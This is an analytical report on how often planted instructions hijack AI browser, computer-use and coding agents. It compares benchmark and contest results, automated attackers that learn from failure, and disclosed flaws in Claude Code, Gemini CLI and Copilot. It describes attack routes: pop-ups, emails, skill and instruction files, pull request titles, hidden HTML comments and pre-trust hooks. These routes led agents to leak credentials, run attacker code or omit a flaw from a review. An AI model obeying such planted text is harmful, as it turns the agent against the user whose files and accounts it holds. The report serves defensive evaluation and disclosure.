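The fallback probably also explains why one of Opus 5's figures got worse after its release. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.56% of attempts against the older coding attacker with thinking on. In the Fable 5.1 card, which included fallbacks for the first time, Anthropic reported 2.68%, with 57% of the valid responses coming from Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, which never fell back to another model in this test, had a rate of about 0.3% in both cards. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5's rate rose to 90.93%, although the model hadn't changed.

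Some of the earlier figures were wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 on screen tasks without thinking, the published attack success rate was 0.39% of attempts, and the corrected rate is 3.57%. The corrected table also shows that attacks succeeded in four scenarios instead of one. The fallbacks may also account for part of the change.

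The stronger attacker's realism is debatable. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this highly permissive, since real attackers don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. That is a good reason not to read 56.87% as the chance that a poisoned code project will hijack an agent in real use. But an attacker who publishes hostile text for anyone's agent to read gets many tries without targeting the same person twice, and can practise on a private copy of a publicly available agent.

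Fable 5.1 was also tested on Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which grew out of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and covers coding, tool use and screen tasks. It replaced Agent Red Teaming because recent Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score there. Anthropic reports that 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 1.0% is an average, and most of the risk was in screen tasks, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

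On its own, this benchmark suggests that coding is fairly safe and screens are the problem, while the table above suggests the reverse. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for contests, and the table's coding and screen rows come from an automated attacker trained on those scenarios.

The benchmark's contents change as well. Anthropic first reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported rates of 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's original 2.0% would therefore show a twofold improvement, but the improvement on the expanded benchmark is nearly fivefold.

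Older browser results are an even worse guide to progress because the tests differ. In one earlier test, Anthropic found that 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded without safeguards. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from a harder test, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that safety declined. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero in the previous automated browser test, so Anthropic hired professional red teamers to find stronger attacks in more complex environments. They developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, which makes comparisons between the two models unfair to Opus 4.7 and may leave weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 undiscovered.

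Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successors on November 9. The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Their system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5's figures changed a lot even though the model did not, so Fable 5.1's results are a poor basis for guessing Fable 5.2's.

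### Comparing developers

Other developers have published less that can be compared. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the card for Opus 4.6 with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but did not break them down by type of agent or report results for repeated attempts. Google described improvements over its earlier models without giving absolute success rates. The comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show what the two companies disclose now.

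Two published success rates may measure unrelated things. VentureBeat reports 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 78.5% for GPT-5.2, but the similarity is a coincidence. The Opus figure is for planted instructions against a screen-based system without safeguards, counting successes within 200 attempts. It is almost certainly the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, since Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from the testing company Promptfoo and is for *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to talk the model into something it should refuse, over conversations of several turns.

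A fairer comparison needs one tester to run the same attacks on every developer's models. Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark comes closest to this. In the version that Anthropic published with Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for two other variants of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. On the expanded version, Anthropic reports rates of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company.

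The conditions still weren't equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards, though the later round included Fable's cyber and biology classifiers and the fallback. It tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may have had protections of their own. Any hidden protections should have made the other models look better than they are, so this difference doesn't explain Claude's lead.

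The selection of attacks is harder to judge. Gray Swan keeps attacks that worked on several of the models in its contests, and models that took part tend to do worse afterwards because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore warned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable with the rest, and later reported only models that hadn't been targets. But a new model may share weaknesses with a predecessor that was a target, and it is unclear how much this affects each company's models. The large gap is decent evidence that recent Claude models resist these particular attacks better, but much weaker evidence about how the models would compare if someone spent a month attacking each one.

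For Opus 4.8, Anthropic tried something closer to that. Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which people attacked several companies' models directly without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other developers but worse than Opus 4.7. The contest had 12 scenarios, and its attack success rate is the share of all submitted attempts that succeeded. Each contestant could succeed only once against each model in each scenario but could fail any number of times, so the rate depends partly on how long people kept trying.

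## How often do planted instructions hijack agents that use a screen or browser?

Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and a single model can have results near both ends. Liao and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 83% of tasks on a simulated desktop. In a public contest with prize money, 1.1% of attempts to attack the same model on screen tasks succeeded. Both numbers are correct, so the difference must come from the tests.

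### Fixed attacks on a desktop

All 864 cases in Liao and colleagues' RedTeamCUA benchmark use one hand-written template, with details filled in to suit the task. Each case ran three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. The models in the main test are now old, but the results show a pattern that matters for newer ones.

| Agent | Tried to carry out the attack | Attack succeeded |
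|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Operator, all confirmations approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with its checks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Every agent attempted the attacker's goal more often than it achieved it, and the gap depended mostly on how hard the goal was. Deleting a file can take one command. On the forum, when the goal was to delete or alter something, GPT-4o did so in about 90% of cases. Stealing a file takes several steps, and the agents usually failed at one of them. They stole files more successfully on the chat service, where sending someone a file is normal. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked the file in 27% of those cases.

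Attacks through the chat service also had the highest success rates overall. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a stranger's forum comment.

In 2025, these agents were partly safe because they were bad at using computers, but that protection didn't last. In the 50 high-risk cases where each agent had to find the planted text itself, attacks succeeded about half the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The rate rose to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83% (38 of 46 tasks) for Opus 4.5, which had become good enough at using a computer to finish the attacker's task.

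With Opus 4.6, the attack success rate fell back to 50%. Liao and colleagues read through the runs and found that Opus 4.5 had recognised the attack in three of them and Opus 4.6 in 25. Opus 4.6 completed the attack in the other 25. It never failed by getting lost or mishandling the attacker's task, so the outcome depended only on whether it recognised the attack.

The 83% is a peak from hand-picked cases, and it says little about how Opus 4.5 would have done on all 864.

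### Attacks in plain view

Because screen agents work from images, an attacker can also put instructions in text that anyone can see. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The hostile text appeared in pop-up advertisements, chat messages and emails. A person watching the screen would usually notice it, but the test assumes that the user has walked away. Three language models voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

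These results are also dated. Under Anthropic's computer-use framework, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 17% of the BBC cases and 46% of the Messenger cases, with the other platforms in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 0% on the BBC to 51% on Messenger. Six models running in an open-source browser framework did much worse. On the shopping, travel and news sites, they attempted at least 94% of the attacks, and GPT-5 completed 96.5% of the attacks on the imitation Amazon.

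Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both frameworks. On Amazon, attacks succeeded every time in the browser framework and 32% of the time in Anthropic's. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's extra defences, which probably explain part of it. But the two frameworks were tested on different cases, because a browser agent can't touch local files. On Messenger, attacks succeeded more often in Anthropic's framework (46%) than in the browser framework (17%), which extra defences can't explain.

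A smaller experiment in the same paper, which may matter more, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on an inbox containing hostile emails. The model attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to the ordinary emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Apparently, an agent is more likely to send a message for an attacker when the user's task already involves writing and sending messages.

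### No successes in 140 runs

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), an audit published in June, suggests that many of these attacks would not work on newer models. Saban built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and wrote 56 attack texts by hand, drawing on descriptions in earlier papers. On tasks that took several steps, none of 140 attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. If the runs were independent, the true success rate would be below 2.6% with 95% confidence.

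The paper's headline total of 793 runs includes 564 single-step tests on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which makes it less relevant than it looks. About 6.5% of attacks in those tests succeeded, all by getting the agent to stop working. Before exclusions, attacks on the newer models succeeded in 2 of 158 runs. Both times, the agent stopped on a banking task whose correct answer changed partway through the experiment, and Saban excluded that task.

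Saban also varied the agent's standing instructions. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even when those instructions told it to follow any notice it saw on the page. That experiment had only 24 runs, but it suggests that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from a carefully worded warning.

Saban argues that the high hijacking rates in the literature, between 42% and 98%, give a misleading picture of current agents. Those rates mostly come from tests of GPT-4o, the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or whichever model did worst in each paper. Of six papers in the audit, four tested a model that is no longer available, using attack texts that the researchers never released, so nobody can repeat the measurements. Saban also cites Anthropic's own browser test, in which the share of scenarios where an attack succeeded dropped from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6.

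The point about old models is largely right, but it doesn't invalidate RedTeamCUA's results. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and attacks still succeeded against it in half of the high-risk cases. Saban's benchmark includes no attacks like these, so it can't show whether they would work on Sonnet 4.6.

Saban's explanation for the high rates is also shaky. Saban attributes the successful attacks to programs that searched for unnatural wording that safety training doesn't cover, and argues that text written by a person resembles what the models have learned to reject. But people wrote RedTeamCUA's template. Saban did try an inexpensive automated attacker, with five tries at each combination of task and attack, and it failed in all 100 runs, so this test isn't evidence that automated search makes the difference.

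The 140 runs are also a narrow sample. The 40 that imitated the best-known published attacks used just two tasks, and in 12 of those runs the agent wasn't capable of the ordinary task. When Saban reran 50 cases from VPI-Bench, pop-ups, which had fooled nearly every browser agent a year earlier, mostly failed against the newer models. The agents attempted the attacker's task in 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 where the hostile text was part of the page's content. (With 20 cases, the true rate could be anything from about 9% to 49%.) Most of the agents that attempted the attacker's task were on their way to sending data out when a login page in the test environment stopped them.

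### The same models with a different kind of file

Saban then attacked the same two models working as coding agents. The attacker put hostile text in *skill files*, instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session, to make the agent send out private code or credentials. The strongest hand-written attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6, in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4, and in 96 of 100 against a smaller version of GPT-5.4.

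Saban concludes that developers have trained their models heavily against web page attacks, which researchers test often, but much less against attacks through skill files. The results mostly fit that conclusion. Saban tried three attacks on Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded in 40 of 120 runs. All 40 successes came from one attack, to which the model was highly vulnerable. GPT-5.4 was more broadly vulnerable, with an average success rate of 67% over its set of attacks.

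The comparison is also less even than Saban suggests. An agent can do its job while ignoring orders on a shopping page, but it is meant to follow its skill files, so it is harder for the model to judge which instructions in them to reject. Still, a low rate in a browser test does not guarantee a low rate for the same model with a terminal.

### Attackers that learn from failure

Saban fixed the hand-written attacks in advance. Real attackers can see what failed and try something else, and testers already knew that this makes a big difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used simulated tools instead of a screen. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the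 UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the rate rose to 81% on tasks they hadn't used to develop the attacks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

That model was retired long ago, but Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, ran a similar test with newer models and a full desktop. They drew 50 cases at random from the forum part of RedTeamCUA and compared three attackers. The first was the benchmark's hand-written template, the second was a language model that wrote a new attack for each case, and the third was the same system with feedback, so that it could apply lessons from its failures to later cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task in the same run.

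| Model | Hand-written template | Automated, no feedback | Automated, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The template alone never hijacked Gemini 3.5 Flash. The automated attacker succeeded in 8% of the 50 cases without feedback and in 28% with it. Both automated versions had up to ten attempts per case, so the difference between them shows the effect of feedback. The rise from 0% to 8% is harder to interpret, because the template apparently had only one attempt per case. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the template would just plant the same text again, but an agent can respond differently to the same text. When CAISI repeated five fixed attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

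The sample of 50 cases is also small, so a result of 14 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 42%. The ranking of the attackers is more reliable than the exact rates because it was the same on all three models. Two other automated attackers from earlier work reached at most 14% on any of the three models.

This attacker receives a record of what the agent did and any reasoning the model returns. An outsider can't get that from a stranger's computer, but can buy access to the same product and practise on it. Xiong and colleagues tested whether lessons from practice carry over to a different model. They took two lessons that the system had learned from Opus 4.6 and gave them, one at a time, to an attacker targeting Gemini 3.5 Flash without feedback. One lesson raised the success rate from 8% to 18%, and the other raised it to 12%. In a separate test on a new kind of task,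 with a single attempt per case, the full set of lessons raised the rate on Gemini from 6% to 26%.

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a second system of this type, an automated attacker that spreads an attack over several steps and revises it based on how the agent responds. On 24 forum cases from RedTeamCUA, with at most three attempts each, it succeeded in 16 against the Chinese model Qwen3.5-Plus and in four against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

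Despite its better result, Sonnet 5.5 finished the user's task in only 42% of runs overall, and in none under the crudest attacks. Rong and colleagues observed that Anthropic's service scanned new screenshots for injections and refused to continue when it found one. An attacker who can't take over such an agent can still stop it, which would be enough for some attackers.

Rong and colleagues also ran 576 cases in which the agent worked through tools. A single direct instruction never succeeded against any of the four models they tried, including GPT-5.4, which had also resisted every attack in Saban's 140 browser runs. But Conartist succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 21% of cases. This is the clearest sign that Saban's zero success rate depended as much on the attacks used as on the model's resistance.

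Wording also matters in finished products. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports a test of four commercial browser agents. The researchers put a page of reviews on their own site and asked each agent for a recommendation 20 times per attack. With plain planted instructions, Microsoft's Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing in 20% of trials, while Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Codex browser never did. With a different kind of planted text, the rates rose to 100% for Edge, 60% for Comet and 20% for Codex. The change made no difference for the fourth agent, Brave's assistant. Twenty trials per attack on a single page can't establish a general rate for any of these products. A user who got a bad recommendation would have little reason to suspect it, because it doesn't delete or send anything.

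### A contest with 464 attackers

People may find attacks that programs miss. Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition, run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants attacked models without knowing which one they were attacking. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models.

Planted instructions hijacked all 13 models at least once. The attacks' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that worked through tools were hijacked most often, in 4.8% of attempts, followed by screen agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was hijacked in 16.2% of attempts on screen tasks, nearly double its rate with tools, and Opus 4.5 was also hijacked more often on screen tasks (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%).

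These rates are much lower than RedTeamCUA's, partly because most scenarios in the contest required the agent to take the harmful action and then write a final answer that gave no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the requirements for its final answer in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 met them in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts, four times its official rate. Its final message usually gave some hint of what it had done, which is useful if the user reads it in time, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

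The denominator also includes many practice attempts. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The average also counts beginners and experts equally, although a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.

However, at least one attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes kept rising at a fairly steady pace until the contest ended, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

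The contest was in one respect easier than a real attack, because participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action to trigger, and the agent always read the planted text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That seems fair for the average participant, but a determined expert who worked on one product for a month might well do better than the average of 464 people whose experience varied widely.

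Afterwards the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry, and adds that more capable models were not consistently safer.

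### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

The contest's 8,648 successful attacks include near-duplicates, so the total doesn't show how varied they are. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Repetition can also weaken the defences that developers build from such collections. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two existing attack programs against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks that used tools. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies against attack methods that neither had seen. The most effective of these methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection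 in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

He and colleagues think the attack programs kept reusing the same tricks. Rewarding a program for each success favors repeating whatever works, and both programs' safeguards against repetition only checked whether the wording was new. By the researchers' own measure of variety, the two collections of attacks gained little variety after an early point. Training a model on thousands of versions of one trick teaches it to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

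The finding, which made news on November 20, is easy to overstate. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, and that the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already broke them on the untrained model. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, for four pairs in all. The larger collection did worse in three of them, but the difference was only one or two tasks in every pair except the first. The experiment also compares two trained models with each other, so it doesn't show that training made an agent worse than it would have been without training.

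He and colleagues then built an attack program that earns extra reward for using a kind of attack it hasn't used before, and combined it with a new training method. Attackers with about 250 tries per task then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against any of the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training (65%, up from 62%). Because the training method changed too, these results can't be credited entirely to the variety of attacks.

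None of these agents used a screen, and their models were far smaller than those in commercial products. But the problem applies to tests as much as to training. If a developer reports that its agent withstood thousands of attacks, readers also need to know how many different kinds of attack it faced.

### Why the rates differ so much

Two teams tested Opus 4.6 with the same hand-written attack template. Liao and colleagues measured a 50% attack success rate, and Xiong and colleagues measured 16%. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of cases. Liao and colleagues used the cases where earlier agents had done worst, while Xiong and colleagues drew theirs at random from the forum and left out the chat service, where attacks work best. Xiong and colleagues also required the agent to finish the user's task. When they switched to the attacker with feedback, the success rate against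 the same model on their random cases rose from 16% to 54%.

Much of the gap between Opus 4.5's two rates, 83% and 1.1%, comes from how they were counted. The 83% is the share of hand-picked tasks on which the attack succeeded, and the 1.1% is the share of all attempts, including practice, that succeeded and stayed hidden. Counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who adapt their attacks should do better than a fixed template, and here they seem to have done much worse.

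The user's request may explain the rest. In RedTeamCUA, the user tells the agent to install or configure something using instructions it finds online. The agent is supposed to follow the page, so a planted step looks like one more instruction. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, which leaves the agent less to learn from the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro's inbox results also fit this explanation. In one of Saban's tasks, the agent fills in a form to request leave. A web form has no reason to contain other instructions, so a planted one stands out.

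None of these tests measures how likely a hijack is in everyday use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect injections, also warns that attacks on real websites may differ from those in a test set.

The tests are better at showing change, as long as the cases stay the same. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which came out three months later, the success rate of the fixed template fell from 16% to 4%, and that of the attacker with feedback, which could adjust to each model, fell from 54% to 24%. The newer model is safer on both measures, but the success rate fell by a factor of four for the fixed template and only a little over two for the attacker with feedback.

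## What have tests of coding agents such as Claude Code found?

A hijacked browser agent can misuse the accounts that the browser is signed in to. A hijacked coding agent can usually reach more, because it can run commands and read the user's files, which often contain *credentials*, the passwords and access keys that open other systems. In the public contest, attackers hijacked coding agents slightly less often than screen agents, so the greater danger of coding agents comes from this access.

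It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, often with nobody watching. Many projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, run an agent automatically whenever somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about 30,300 set-up files on GitHub referred to Claude Code's tool for doing this, 2,200 to Codex's and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI's.

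A coding agent can fail through its model or its harness. The model may read hostile text and decide to act on it, which is an error of judgement. The harness may do something unsafe before the model has decided anything, which is an ordinary software flaw. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a model that never followed injected instructions would have prevented the harm. An update can fix a particular flaw in the harness, but better training only makes errors of judgement rarer.

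### Settings that took effect too early

A project can contain its own Claude Code settings, so that everyone who works on it gets the same setup. These settings can include *hooks*, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Claude Code asks users whether they trust an unfamiliar folder when they open it.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In Anthropic's simplest example, a developer downloads a *repository* (a project's files and their history) to review a proposed change. While starting up, Claude Code reads the project's settings and runs the attacker's hook before asking whether the user trusts the project, even though the answer is supposed to decide whether those settings apply. Anthropic says it fixed all three flaws the same way,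 by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, almost certainly describes the same three flaws, since the dates match. It differs from Anthropic's account on one point, which is that in the first flaw the researchers reported, the hook ran after they had clicked to proceed. The dialog had said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected it to ask again before running the hook, but it didn't. Anthropic fixed that flaw with a clearer warning, which is a weaker remedy than changing when the hook runs.

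The other two flaws took effect before the user consented. In one, a project's settings could approve connected tools in advance, and a tool's start-up command ran while the trust question was still on the screen. In the other, a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, along with the user's secret key for Anthropic's service. That key could give access to files shared by a team. Anthropic fixed the three flaws in 36, 19 and 61 days.

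All three were harness flaws, so even a perfectly sceptical model would have made no difference. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a later flaw in which Claude Code relied on an unchecked file in the repository to decide whether the user already trusted that repository. If the attacker knew or guessed where a trusted folder was, a hostile project could pass as that folder and run its hooks without Claude Code asking the user. Anthropic fixed this too.

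In April 2026, Google repaired a similar flaw in Gemini CLI that let an outsider load hostile content as the agent's configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reports that commands then ran on the host machine before the sandbox started. The flaw affected unattended automated jobs, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The flaw's severity score is 10.0, the maximum, on the current scale and 7.8 on the older one.

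In September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported another harness flaw, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users can *pin* a plugin, which is supposed to hold it at one exact version. But the owner of the plugin's repository could swap the pinned version for malicious code without the user clicking anything.

### Instruction files and documentation

Settings control the harness, while files such as CLAUDE.md contain instructions for the model, as the skill files in Saban's test did. Isbarov and colleagues tested what happens when an outsider supplies such a file.

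Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a *pull request*. If the change adds an instruction file, an automated reviewer may load that file as the project's own guidance before reading the rest of the change. The researchers created temporary repositories on GitHub, submitted hostile pull requests and ran the vendors' real workflows on them. They tried eleven kinds of attack on Claude, Codex, Gemini and the open-source agent Cline, and each product was vulnerable to at least one that they rated as high severity.

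The table gives the number of successful attacks for each model. Some attacks put hostile text in an issue or the pull request's description, and the others put it in an instruction file.

| Model | Issue or pull request text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
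| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One of the two instruction-file attacks stole credentials, while the other only influenced Claude's review of a pull request. The pull request contained a security module with a subtle weakness, and the instruction file narrowed what Claude should comment on. Claude did not mention the weakness, although it had flagged it in a run without the file. No safeguard on commands would have caught this attack, because the harm came from a comment that Claude left out.

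Isbarov and colleagues mainly blame the harness, which presents an outsider's file as the owner's instructions. They argue that the model then has no way to tell the difference. The model can't tell where the file came from, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted both attacks, presumably because of what the files asked for. So the harness made the attacks possible, and the model's judgement determined whether they succeeded. Two attacks with five runs each are weak evidence that the newer models are safe. An attack that fails in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

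The surroundings mattered in other ways. When the researchers moved the credential theft to Hugging Face, another site for sharing code and models, the pull request text that had failed against Claude Code on GitHub and GitLab succeeded in all five runs. Simulated tests would have missed most of the successful attacks. Of 69 attack routes that the researchers compared, 14 worked in live runs. AgentDojo predicted only four of those, and two other simulators predicted none, because their mock terminals don't contain the credentials that a real job leaves on disk. (None of the three was designed for this purpose.)

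A one-line change that stops a job from saving its GitHub credential to disk reduced the number of successful pull-request attacks from nine to six, with no effect on ordinary reviews. Limiting automatic review to people on a trusted list stopped all nine, but maintainers of public projects often want automatic review specifically for outsiders' contributions.

Hostile text can reach an agent through ordinary documentation as well as special files. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code and Codex through a software library's documentation. The user asked the agent to test the library's security, a job that both vendors advertise. The researchers had added material that made a hostile program look like one of the library's own security checks. The agents ran it, which let the attacker execute code on the user's machine.

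Claude Code ran in auto mode and Codex in a similar setting, both without custom configuration. The researchers built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected something wrong with the planted files but still ran the program.

Both the model and the classifier that was supposed to check it misjudged this. The task made that harder to judge, since running a project's security checks is a reasonable part of a security review. According to AI Now, Claude Code did stop a cruder trick in May 2026, when the maintainer of a Java testing tool planted an instruction telling agents to delete tests and code.

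AI Now says that it repeated its attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work on four models, but not how often it does. The institute concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted data. That would rule out most of what people use coding agents for, and one attack isn't enough to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. But the demonstration makes it hard to justify letting an agent review suspicious code on a machine that holds anything valuable.

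Neither vendor's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. AI Now contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. In mid-2026, Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, made a similar point about Claude Code by demonstrating that a repository that looks clean can still let an outsider take control of the machine (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, 2026).

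### Issues and pull requests

An attack planted in a project's files works only if somebody downloads them or an agent reviews them, but anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports on attacks through text posted on GitHub, which the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. Text in a pull request's title got Claude Code's security reviewer to run commands and reveal credentials. Comments on an issue got Gemini CLI's automated agent to reveal a secret key. Copilot followed instructions hidden in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, but only after a person had assigned it the issue.

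All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid small rewards:

- Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools that the attack had used. It updated its documentation but published no security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions.
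- GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue. It later paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the design.

Guan considers these repairs superficial. The models were wrong to obey the text, but the harness had also given a reviewer powerful tools and secret keys that it didn't need for the job. Blocking one tool leaves that arrangement in place, and Guan expects that a reworded attack would still work on Claude Code, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. The pull request text that Isbarov and colleagues wrote failed against every Claude model they tried on GitHub, so the wording and the set-up matter.

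In August 2026 the security company Novee presented another set of attacks at the Black Hat conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue could compromise automated agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to SC Media, hidden instructions in an issue could get Claude Code to run an attacker's code, which could expose access keys and allow changes to the repository. That attack worked only if the model followed the instructions. Novee's Gemini CLI finding was the configuration flaw that Google had fixed in April.

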